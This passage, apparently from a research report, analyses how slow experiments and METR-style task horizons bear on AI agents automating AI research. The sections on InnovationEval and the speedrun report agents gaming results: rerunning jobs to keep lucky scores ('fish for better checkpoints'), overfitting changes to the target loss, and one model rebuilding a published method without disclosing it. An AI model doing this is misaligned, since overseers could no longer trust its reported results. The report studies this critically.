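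An agent can also learn something before a check is complete, either by stopping a training run whose loss looks poor or by starting with a smaller test. AlphaEvolve tests new programs on small or easy cases first, and *EvoAlloc* (2026) decides for each candidate whether to test it fully, test it partly or discard it. Suppose an agent can reject 90% of its day-long experiments after a tenth of the time. The average check then takes 0.19 days, so the agent in the earlier example gets about 1,580 checks in its month instead of 300, and its chance of success rises from 26% to 79%. This assumes that it never rejects an experiment that would have worked.

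The 114-year figure in Rozanov and colleagues' table also assumes that checks run one at a time. A lab that could afford 1,000 machines would finish a million one-hour checks in 42 days. When checks run in parallel, the total time can depend more on the number of successive rounds than on the number of checks. CUDA Agent's main training stage used about 150,000 attempts, in 150 rounds of about 1,000 each. If every attempt took a day, running them one after another would take about 420 years, but running each round in parallel would take five months.

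The formula for success also assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. KernelBench shows how misleading the second assumption can be. The model DeepSeek-V3 beat PyTorch on 4% of the middle-level tasks with one attempt per task. If every task had a 4% chance, 100 attempts at each would beat PyTorch on 98% of them, but the model managed only 37%. On 34 of the simplest-level tasks, it never wrote a correct kernel in 100 attempts. On problems like these, faster checks would help little unless the model also got better.

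Attempts are not independent if an agent learns from earlier results, and the evidence on how much agents learn is mixed. Ouyang and colleagues gave models ten attempts per task and found that revising earlier kernels beat starting afresh in five of six comparisons. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026), models gained most from the first round of feedback and progressively less from later ones. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built an agent that forms a hypothesis, predicts the result, runs the test and revises its ideas. Its task was to design an algorithm for finding patterns in DNA. Seven of ten versions of this loop did no better than independent attempts by the same model. The full version did worse than they did and used seven to eight times as much text. Feedback may have helped more with kernels because compiler errors point to a specific fault.

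How slow experiments limit an agent depends on how much it learns from each result. If its attempts are independent, it can run them all at once, and the main limit is the cost of the machines. If each attempt builds on the last, the agent needs fewer attempts but has to wait for each one. Novikov and colleagues note that slow checks restrict how many successive changes AlphaEvolve can make, unless each check can be split across machines.

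## Do measurements of AI task horizons count the time spent waiting for compute?

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do is METR's time horizon, or task horizon, introduced in 2025. It is the length of task, in human expert time, that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. People who train models spend many of their hours waiting, so the meaning of the figure depends on whether waiting counts as part of the expert's time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) sets out the method, but its account of how people were timed does not settle this. Waiting probably counts in the research tasks, but the runs in those tasks seem to be short, so the horizon is a poor guide to research in which each experiment takes a day or more.

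### How METR calculates a horizon

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven problems in machine learning research, each with a length of eight hours. The other 66 tasks are single steps that take up to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. The calculation has five steps:

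1. Skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, attempt the tasks. Their attempts, more than 800 of them, took 2,529 hours in total.
2. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. If two people succeed in two hours and eight hours, the geometric mean is the square root of 2 × 8, or four hours, while the ordinary mean would be five. One very slow attempt therefore has less influence. Where METR has no usable human time, its researchers estimate one.
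3. Each agent attempts every task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rate as tasks get longer.
5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80% is the 80% horizon.

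The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The 80% horizons in the study were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86, and an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% chance on a 24-minute task and a 20% chance on a ten-hour one.

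These chances are averages over tasks that differ a great deal. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR describes the horizon as a measure of difficulty, so it is also not the time an agent spends working. METR finds that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. They often write a program in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly, and they need to look up less.

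### The latest values

OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes in spring 2025. By the end of that year, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

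The interval was so wide because the model could already do most of the tasks. METR had few very long tasks, and Cotra notes that the times humans would need for them were more often guessed than measured. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

METR has since added tasks to the set, including more open-ended ones and some that would take people far longer than the originals. The new results appeared on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing an article in The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every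 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year.

The growth rate of the time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

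The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Increasing an AI system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

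### The clock during a training run

The people who attempted HCAST tasks worked in the same computer environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. Kwa and colleagues say they recorded the duration of each attempt, which most naturally means all the time from start to finish. But they don't say whether anyone stopped the clock while a program ran, or whether people could do something else in the meantime.

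Kwa and colleagues are more exact about timing the shortest tasks, where the timer starts after the general instructions and stops as soon as the person chooses an answer. They also watched recordings of 50 attempts to see where the time went. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the sample, people spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they needed to know, such as how to set up a network connection. Kwa and colleagues give no figure for time spent waiting.

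For much of HCAST, the omission hardly matters. A person who is fixing a bug or converting a data file rarely waits long for the computer. It matters more for RE-Bench, where at least five of the seven tasks involve training a model:

| RE-Bench task | Goal | Involves training? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a fine-tuning script (one that trains an existing model further) run faster without changing what it does | Yes |
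| Optimize a Kernel | Write a fast GPU program for a running total | No |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose table of word representations is scrambled | Yes |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Predict the best size and training length for a larger model from small runs | Yes |
| Restricted Architecture | Build a text-prediction model without division or exponentiation | Yes |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn a small language model into a good chatbot | Yes |
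| Scaffolding for Rust | Get GPT-3.5 to solve programming-contest problems | No |

These tasks have no natural end, so METR did not measure how long people took to finish them. It gave people eight hours and told them to get the best score they could. Kwa and colleagues then counted every task as eight hours long, and set the pass mark for agents at the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on it. These people could use AI tools, which may have raised the pass marks.

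An ordinary eight-hour limit includes time spent waiting for a model to train. Someone who trains a model for three hours has five left, apart from any work they can do while it trains. This is the most likely reading, but the description could also mean a limit on working time alone.

Whichever reading is right, the runs in these tasks must have been fairly short. The study used about 2,000 GPU-hours on H100s, a type of data-centre GPU, for all its RE-Bench work, including preliminary experiments. It covered 16 models, but the oldest, GPT-2, could not attempt these tasks. If the other 15 each made eight attempts at each of the seven tasks, the 840 attempts used an average of no more than about 2.4 GPU-hours each.

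The Scaling Law Experiment task uses very small training runs. The target model needs 5 × 10^17 arithmetic operations to train, but each trial run must stay below 10^16, a fiftieth as many. An H100 can perform up to about 10^15 operations a second, so the largest permitted trial would take about ten seconds at full speed and under two minutes at a tenth of that speed. Someone working on this task could try dozens of settings in a day, but a researcher making the same kind of prediction for a frontier model would wait far longer for each trial.

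The schedule for testing a new model also limits how long the runs can be. METR launches about 1,000 attempts and expects them to take about a day if nothing goes wrong, which is too short for a training run of several days. In practice, the whole process takes at least one to two weeks, because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to check for cheating. This schedule is for the tasks METR used before the November update.

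### Two eight-hour tasks

Suppose one task takes eight hours of coding, and another takes one hour of coding followed by seven hours of waiting for a model to train. Under METR's method, both tasks are eight hours long if waiting counts, but the second is only one hour long if it doesn't.

The table compares them for a hypothetical agent that has a two-hour horizon and codes ten times as fast as a person but has the same hardware. It uses the value of β from the earlier example.

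| | Eight hours of coding | One hour of coding, seven of training |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted success if waiting counts | 23% | 23% |
| Predicted success if only hands-on time counts | 23% | 64% |
| Time the agent takes | 48 minutes | 7 hours 6 minutes |
| Speedup over a person | 10 | 1.13 |

The last two rows do not depend on how METR measures the task. An agent that succeeds at both tasks gets the first result more than seven hours sooner than a person would, but the second only 54 minutes sooner.

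The second task is probably easier than the first, though perhaps harder than an ordinary hour of coding. In AXRP's interview, Rein suggested that one way to think about what the horizon measures is the number of actions a task requires, but warned that this is hard to define. Launching a seven-hour run is a single action. But a programmer can usually find and fix a mistake in ordinary code within minutes by running it, while a mistake in the training setup may not show until the run ends.

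Agents find this kind of work difficult. Kwa and colleagues found that every model they tested often had trouble judging whether its answer was right when it had no clear feedback or easy way to check. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length required the agent to guess a hidden function when each test used a lot of resources. Counting only hands-on time could therefore make slow experiments look easier than they are, while counting all the waiting time makes them look harder.

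How waiting affects the trend depends on which tasks contain it. If it doubled the length of every task, every horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. But suppose one-hour tasks contain no waiting and eight-hour tasks are half waiting. A rise in an agent's horizon from one hour to eight is three doublings by METR's measure, but only two in hands-on time, which rises from one hour to four. Correcting for this requires knowing how much of each human attempt was waiting.

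The share of waiting also depends on who does the task. On METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A training run, however, takes the same time whoever launches it. If a contractor needs five hours of coding and three of training, the wait is three eighths of the task. A maintainer who codes five times as fast finishes in four hours and spends three of them waiting. Experienced researchers at an AI company may therefore spend a larger share of their time waiting than METR's contractors did on the same task, and they would gain less from an agent that only codes faster.

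### How many loops fit into a horizon

METR wants each task to be one connected piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could solve them at the same time. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before. This resembles a series of experiments in which each depends on the last, so a horizon might seem to show how many experiments in a row an agent can manage.

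For that, we need the loop length as well. Sixteen hours holds 32 loops of half an hour but only two of eight hours, if waiting counts. Now suppose that every loop includes 15 minutes of hands-on time and the rest is waiting. If only hands-on time counts, 16 hours covers 64 loops of either kind, although the slow ones take far longer to complete:

| Loop length | Loops in 16 hours if waiting counts | Loops in 16 hours if only hands-on time counts | Calendar time for 64 loops |
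|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 32 | 64 | 32 hours |
| 8 hours | 2 | 64 | about 21 days |

For the slow loops, the two ways of counting differ by a factor of 32. The same horizon could mean that an agent has shown it can act on one result and then finish, or that it has shown it can keep a line of research going for three weeks. Keeping research going that long may not be much harder than completing 64 quick loops if the agent keeps good notes. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent, which relied on a log of this kind, kept its project going for ten weeks, longer than any horizon METR has measured.

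A working week of about 40 hours holds 80 half-hour loops, five eight-hour loops, or one loop with an hour of work and a 24-hour run. An agent whose horizon grows tenfold may be able to take on a project with ten times as many steps, but each 24-hour run still takes 24 hours unless the agent changes the run. Kwa and colleagues point out that a future AI that can do everything people can might have an infinite horizon, but Amdahl's law would still limit how much it could speed up a loop with a long run.

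### From a horizon to a research speedup

Kwa and colleagues predicted in 2025 that AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, the level of the November results. They name compute and researcher time as the main inputs to that research, but a horizon concerns only researcher time. Even for researcher time, METR cautions that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's normal work, because that work depends more on background knowledge and other people than the test tasks do, and a program can rarely score it.

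Converting a task horizon into researcher uplift would require a record of how long people working with an AI of that ability spend writing instructions, waiting for the AI, checking its output and doing some of the work themselves. Screen recordings or detailed logs could provide this record.

A standard economic formula shows what else is needed. Suppose coding takes a share a of a researcher's time and AI makes it g times faster. The researcher's uplift U is then

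U = [a × g^(σ−1) + (1 − a)]^(1/(σ−1))

where σ measures how easily extra code can take the place of other work. If coding is half the job and becomes ten times faster, U is 1.8 when code cannot replace anything else (σ = 0), about 3.2 when σ approaches 1, and 5.5 when σ is 2. A horizon does not supply a, g or σ. The result is also a gain per hour of researcher time, so finding the R&D speedup requires a further calculation that includes compute.

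Even the time people spend on a task has become hard to measure. METR found in 2025 that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower, and it began a larger study that August. Becker, Rush and colleagues judged the new data unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026), mainly because many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Their absence probably made the measured benefit too small. The recorded times were also unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. The same problem arises when a researcher starts a training run and works on another project until the result arrives, because those hours are not spent on the original task.

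The November tasks also cover some of the judgement research requires. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. A long horizon on automatically scored coding tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can choose experiments well, a skill that matters most when runs are long.

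METR has also tried measuring uplift directly. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of "active human time" to make a fine-tuning script run faster, much as in the first RE-Bench task. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 active hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup.

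Active time is close to what this report calls hands-on time, so the pilot avoids much of the ambiguity in the horizon. But the calendar speedup could differ. If both groups had also spent four hours waiting for test runs, the total would have fallen from 12 hours to 8.4, a speedup of 1.4. The wait might also have shrunk as the work went on, because the participants were trying to speed up the script they had to run.

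## Do AI agents do better when experiments take minutes?

AI agents have repeatedly improved training code in projects where each run takes minutes and ends in a single score. They have done worse in longer research projects, where they sometimes waited for hours on a run that had already crashed. But the quick tasks are also easier in other ways, since they tend to have clear scores, small codebases and published solutions. None of the studies below varied only the length of the wait, so they cannot show how much of the difference the wait causes.

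### The NanoGPT speedrun

NanoGPT is a small program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy for training language models. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024, people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The starting model had 124 million parameters. Contestants must use eight H100 GPUs and reach a validation loss of 3.28 on a sample of web text. They can change almost everything else, including the model's design and the low-level code.

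By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. Another five records followed by the end of April. METR used an AI model to help rate how hard each idea in the first 77 records would have been to think of. Easy and moderately hard ideas accounted for a factor of about 21. The harder ones included Muon, a new optimizer (the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the parameters). Developers of some much larger models have since adopted it, but other speedrun discoveries may not carry over as well.

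Four of the 77 records are credited to an AI agent alongside a person, and METR placed none of them among the deeper ideas. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* compares two of them with Muon, which made training 21% faster. One agent replaced Python loops with faster library calls, for a gain of about 1.2%, and another combined two GPU operations into one. A third agent also noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the program's settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

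METR warned against concluding that agents have shallower ideas than people, since four recent human records picked at random might look much the same. It is also unclear how much the human partners contributed, how much compute the agents used and how many of their attempts failed. Still, the four records set with agents are an advance on 2025, when agents in the Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark struggled to match the next record even when given the previous record's code and detailed hints.

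### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR published a test of how much agents could improve a recent record without human help. METR gave each of six models up to five days and up to $10,000 for AI and GPU costs. Each agent could use 32 H100s and run several experiments at once. The agents started from record 78, which has a training time of 85.56 seconds.

METR summarised the results with a new measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

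To estimate how long a person takes to speed up training, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model judge the work behind each record. Both methods suggested that a 1% speedup takes about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, which gave them expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. The older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement.

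The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The speedups themselves do not depend on this assumption, and they are small for agents that could test an idea in under two minutes. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only the changes behind about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected others as too closely fitted to the target, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the required loss. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the code, most of which adjusted a few numerical settings. Its best idea, which the maintainer liked, was a faster way to load the training data. It found this by measuring how long each training step took.

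One possible explanation is METR's apple-picking model, which assumes that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement. The agent finds these quickly and cheaply, so it beats people on a small budget, but extra money brings little once it has found them all. Shorter experiments would let such an agent reach its limit sooner but wouldn't raise that limit. People also spend much of their time looking for ideas, and one contributor METR interviewed said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

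Noise can also make an agent look better than it is, as it did with the first scores in the *Athanor* project. Fast experiments give the agent more chances of a lucky result. If no change has any effect and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3%, the best of ten attempts will look about 0.5% faster on average, and the best of a thousand about 1% faster. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress in this way until METR repeated the measurements.

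Claimed improvements are also easier to check when experiments are fast. METR ran each one at least 40 more times, which takes about an hour at the current record time. Forty repeats of a week-long training run, one after another, would take nine months, so a reported gain on a slow task may be based on a single run.

### Agents that run the whole loop

Karpathy's autoresearch, released in 2026, applies the speedrun idea to a single agent, which repeatedly edits a training script, runs it and checks the validation loss. It has sped up nanochat, Karpathy's small program for training a chatbot. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that autoresearch automates only the coding and the experiments, since a person has already chosen the problem and the measure of success.

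The same task can also be used to train the agent. *RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops* describes a system that used 495 steps of reinforcement learning to make a 14-billion-parameter model better at proposing changes to Karpathy's script.

In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents on three tasks of this kind. Each agent specialised in one area, such as the model's design or the training schedule, and could see the results of the others' experiments. People set up the tasks but did not intervene once the search began.

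| Task | Goal | Trials | Score before and after | Trials that set a new best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | Predict text as well as possible with a 16-megabyte model and code, after ten minutes of training on eight H100s | 900 | 1.0810 → 1.0722 (lower is better) | 36 |
| NanoChat-D12 | Score as high as possible on a set of language tests within a fixed training budget | 200 | 0.1618 → 0.2244 (higher is better) | 5 |
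| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | Train an image classifier to 96% accuracy as fast as possible | 97 | 26.4 → 25.1 seconds | 4 |

The improvement was 0.8% on the first task, 39% on the second and 4.6% on the third. The first and third starting points came from public contests in which people had already done much of the work, so there was less left to improve. On NanoChat-D12, the second task, an agent found that one part of the model was using a slow routine and replaced it with a faster one. Other agents then used the time saved to train on more text. The starting score on that task came from a single run, but a 39% gain is probably too large to be noise.

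Only 45 of the 1,197 trials set a new best score. Another 592 ran correctly without beating the best score, and the rest crashed or broke a rule, for example by exceeding the size limit. At this rate, about one in 27, an agent limited to ten trials would more likely than not find no improvement.

The agents also learned from their results. In a separate comparison of 200 trials each on Parameter Golf, the team that could see the record of earlier trials set a new best 16 times and improved the score by 0.73%, while agents without that record set three new bests and improved it by 0.33%. Smith's DNA agent did not benefit from earlier results in this way. The difference may be because many small changes to training code can add up, so each success gives the next agent a better starting point.

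Training on Parameter Golf took at most ten minutes, but a single agent completed only 2.26 trials an hour, or about one every 27 minutes, because evaluation, queues and the agent's own work also took time. Ning and colleagues say this kind of research requires quick results, because a result helps the search only if it arrives in time to shape later trials. They also say that their agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as original as the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

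### Longer research projects

On RE-Bench, the best AI agents of 2024 scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the *AI R&D Evaluation Report* shows the humans narrowly ahead when both had eight hours. Later benchmarks have given agents half a day or more.

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five award-winning or highlighted papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code. An agent had to invent a method that beat the best older one, with one GPU, 12 hours and $10 of AI use. An agent based on GPT-5 made three attempts at each task. One of the 15 attempts succeeded, and it also beat the paper's own method.

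The agent submitted a result for the main part of each task about eight times on average, with the first after 99 minutes. More submissions did not clearly mean a better result. The task with the most, about 13, had the second-lowest average score relative to the published method. Scores typically stopped improving after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best attempt at each task another 12 hours and another $10, but the agent spent most of the extra time repeating and repairing earlier work.

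Some of the failures came directly from waiting. A Claude agent started a training run whose log file stopped growing at 12:57 p.m. It checked the file at least six times that evening, noticed that the timestamp had not changed, and decided that the computer was probably slow to write to it. At 10:13 p.m. it was still waiting for the run, which had crashed. Another agent started three runs in parallel, saw empty logs and cancelled all three after 52 minutes because it assumed they had failed. The same misjudgements would waste only a few minutes in the speedrun, and a ten-minute limit like Parameter Golf's would end a stalled run automatically.

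Agents had similar problems on *InnovatorBench*, another set of AI research tasks. They were impatient and managed their computing resources badly. They needed more than 11 hours to reach their best scores, while the ResearchGym agent stopped improving after nine, so how long an agent keeps improving varies with the tasks and the agent.

Faster experiments would not have solved all the problems agents had in ResearchGym. Garikaparthi and colleagues told an agent the main idea of the missing method, and it still failed to beat the older methods. On one task, the idea was to train a model on artificially generated experience, but the agent's generator never produced any. Agents also kept returning to the same kind of solution. In more than 20 attempts at one task, every method was a variation on the same approach. Faster experiments would mainly have let these agents test more variations.

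GPT-5 is now well behind the strongest models, but newer ones have also struggled. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents the first results of InnovationEval, a test by Epoch AI in which an agent has to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. It compares the gain from the agent's technique with the gain from SDPO, a recently published technique in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. *RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops* also used SDPO to train its agent.

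GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper, each received 3,000 GPU-hours. A typical reinforcement-learning job in the *Athanor* project takes 1.6 hours. With eight GPUs per experiment, the budget covers about 234 experiments of that length, or 2,250 of the ten-minute runs in Parameter Golf.

Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment. But the method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared the two at similar training times and excluded gains from repeated runs. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models had rerun nearly identical training jobs and kept the luckiest results, although they recognized in their notes that this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described the purpose as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model. Agents can therefore waste a large compute budget on random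 variation in longer projects too.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, also fell short of the SDPO paper's result, even though the paper was probably in their training data. Astra came closest by rebuilding part of the method, which it did not disclose. Fable 5.1 tried to build it but stopped after several bad results. Agents in ResearchGym also fell short when they had the right idea.

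### A test with faster GPUs

Zhang and colleagues came close to testing the effect of faster experiments. They had three agents each write three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, choosing the questions and running the experiments themselves. Three AI reviewers inspected the code and logs for each of the 117 papers and scored the paper out of ten. None was good enough for a leading conference.

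Eight of the topics needed a GPU. Zhang and colleagues repeated these with one of the agents, OpenAI's Codex, replacing the A6000 with the much faster H100 and keeping the budget the same. The average score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. They concluded that the agent was limited by how well it designed experiments, not by compute.

This is useful evidence against the idea that slow experiments are the main problem, but it rests on only 24 papers for each type of GPU. When a different AI reviewer scored Codex's papers, the standard deviation was 0.85. If the scores in this test varied as much, chance would often produce a gap of a quarter of a point in either direction, so the test could have missed a modest benefit. Zhang and colleagues also list the faster hardware as one H100 in their setup description but as eight in their results, so the agent may have had more GPUs as well as faster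 ones.

Codex was also the agent least likely to benefit from faster GPUs, because it planned only 5.7 experiments per paper, compared with 10.6 for Claude Code and 13.2 for Kimi Code. The table shows how often each agent's papers relied on too few experiments, such as a test on a single small dataset.

| Agent | Topics that need only ordinary processors | Topics that need a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13% | 33% |
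| Codex | 40% | 42% |
| Kimi Code | 67% | 92% |

Claude Code and Kimi Code fell short much more often on GPU topics, possibly because slow runs left them too little time for more tests. The topics themselves could also explain the difference, since reviewers expect a wider range of tests in fields such as computer vision. Repeating the GPU topics with Claude Code on faster hardware would better show whether the hardware helps.

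Other agents do seem to gain from larger budgets. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on FrontierML, a benchmark from Induction Labs, when they had more compute and data. The claim that "compute is not the bottleneck" may therefore hold only for agents that design weak experiments.

### Short waits or clear scores?

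The table compares the main studies. Its second column shows how long each experiment took or, where the length varied, what resources the agents had.

| Study | Experiments or budget | Clear numerical score? | Standard for success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's speedrun test | under 2 minutes | Yes | Improve a record | 1 to 1.5% faster with the best models |
| Ning and colleagues | up to 10 minutes of training in Parameter Golf | Yes | Improve the starting code | Improved on all three tasks |
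| Garikaparthi and colleagues | 12 hours on one GPU | Yes | Beat the best older method | 1 success in 15 attempts |
| Owen and Bye | 3,000 GPU-hours | Yes | Match a published discovery | 15% of its gain at best |
| Zhang and colleagues | several hours per paper | No | Write a paper worth publishing | No success in 117 papers |

The results get worse down the table, but the standard for success also gets higher. Ning and colleagues count any improvement on the starting code as a success, so Sol's small gain in InnovationEval would qualify. If METR had required an idea as good as Muon, all of its agents would have failed.

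A clear score also matters, however long the experiments take. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a project in which agents worked for six days on the questions behind two unpublished papers, whose authors then reviewed the agents' work. The questions, such as how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, had no single number to improve. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story, the agents could run hundreds of experiments within a few days, so they did not lack results. But they settled on a hypothesis too early, did not go back when their methods failed, and left much of their time and compute unused. The reviewers scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

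By contrast, Anthropic reports that a team of Claude agents outperformed human researchers on an AI safety problem. Anthropic chose a well-specified problem so that its researchers could spend more time on vaguer ones. Of these two cases, the agents succeeded in the one with the clearer goal. But the cases also differ in subject and in how many agents worked together, so they do not show how much a clear score helps by itself.

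Agents also have an advantage on popular quick tasks because people have already found solutions. When METR started agents from a speedrun record set in November 2024, the agents used improvements that people had made since then. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it was applying "known speedrun improvements". METR left these runs out of its main results. It started the main runs from record 78 because the models showed no knowledge of later records. In those runs, the agents had two-minute experiments, a clear score and a single training script, but no published answers to copy, and they gained only 1 to 1.5%. Short experiments are therefore not enough for large gains when people have already found most of the easy improvements.

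The amount of code differs too. A speedrun agent works on one script that it can read in full. A ResearchGym agent has to manage datasets, several older methods and scoring programs, and the records of a long project can be more than it can take in at once. Its performance may decline after nine hours because it has accumulated too much text, however long each experiment takes.

### How to test latency alone

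A few existing results come close to testing whether agents do better with faster experiments. Doubling the time for a project allows about as many experiments as halving the length of each loop. In ResearchGym, an extra 12 hours did not help the agent much, which suggests that faster experiments would not have either. But the extra time went only to the best attempt at each task, which had less room to improve than a typical one.

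The speedrun offers a similar comparison for people. As the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, each further 1% reduction still took about 16 hours of human work. A shorter wait may make little difference when a run already takes only a few minutes, or it may have helped while the remaining ideas became harder to find, which cancelled out the benefit.

METR also shortened the agents' waits while developing its speedrun test. In early versions, each agent had eight GPUs and ran its experiments one at a time. With 32 GPUs and parallel runs, agents spent less time waiting, used their AI budget about twice as fast, and seemed to try slightly more ambitious experiments. This was an informal impression, and the extra GPUs may have contributed to the change as well as the shorter waits.

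A direct test could use the speedrun itself and simply hold back the results. Every agent would have the same model, starting code, score and GPUs, and each experiment would really take about two minutes. Some agents would see the result immediately, while others would receive it after two or eight hours. Suppose that an agent needs ten minutes to prepare each experiment and works on one at a time for five days:

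| Delay added to each result | Loop length | Experiments in five days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 minutes | 600 |
| 2 hours | 2 hours 12 minutes | 54 |
| 8 hours | 8 hours 12 minutes | 14 |

Agents with longer delays would probably do worse, if only because they would run fewer experiments. A second set of agents would each run exactly 54 experiments, however long that took, to test whether waiting does any further harm. If the delay made no difference in this set, slow feedback would hurt agents only by reducing the number of results they get. If the delayed agents still did worse, the cause might be behaviour like that seen in ResearchGym, such as cancelling runs too soon. Delayed agents could also do better if they used the wait to plan more carefully.

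To separate the effect of delay from the effect of clear scoring, half of the agents in each group could receive a reviewer's written comments instead of the exact training time. The experimenters would still measure the time to compare all the agents on the same scale. If the delay did much more harm to agents with vague feedback, then slow experiments and vague feedback would make each other worse in open-ended research. People would also have to do the same tasks with the same delays to show how AI's advantage over them changes.

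Such a test would need many repeats, because agents' results vary so much. In ResearchGym, the standard deviation between attempts at the same task was often around 0.4, on a scale where 1 means matching the published method. With that much variation, a test comparing two delays would need about 63 attempts at each delay to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 in average score at the usual 5% significance level, while ResearchGym used three attempts per task.

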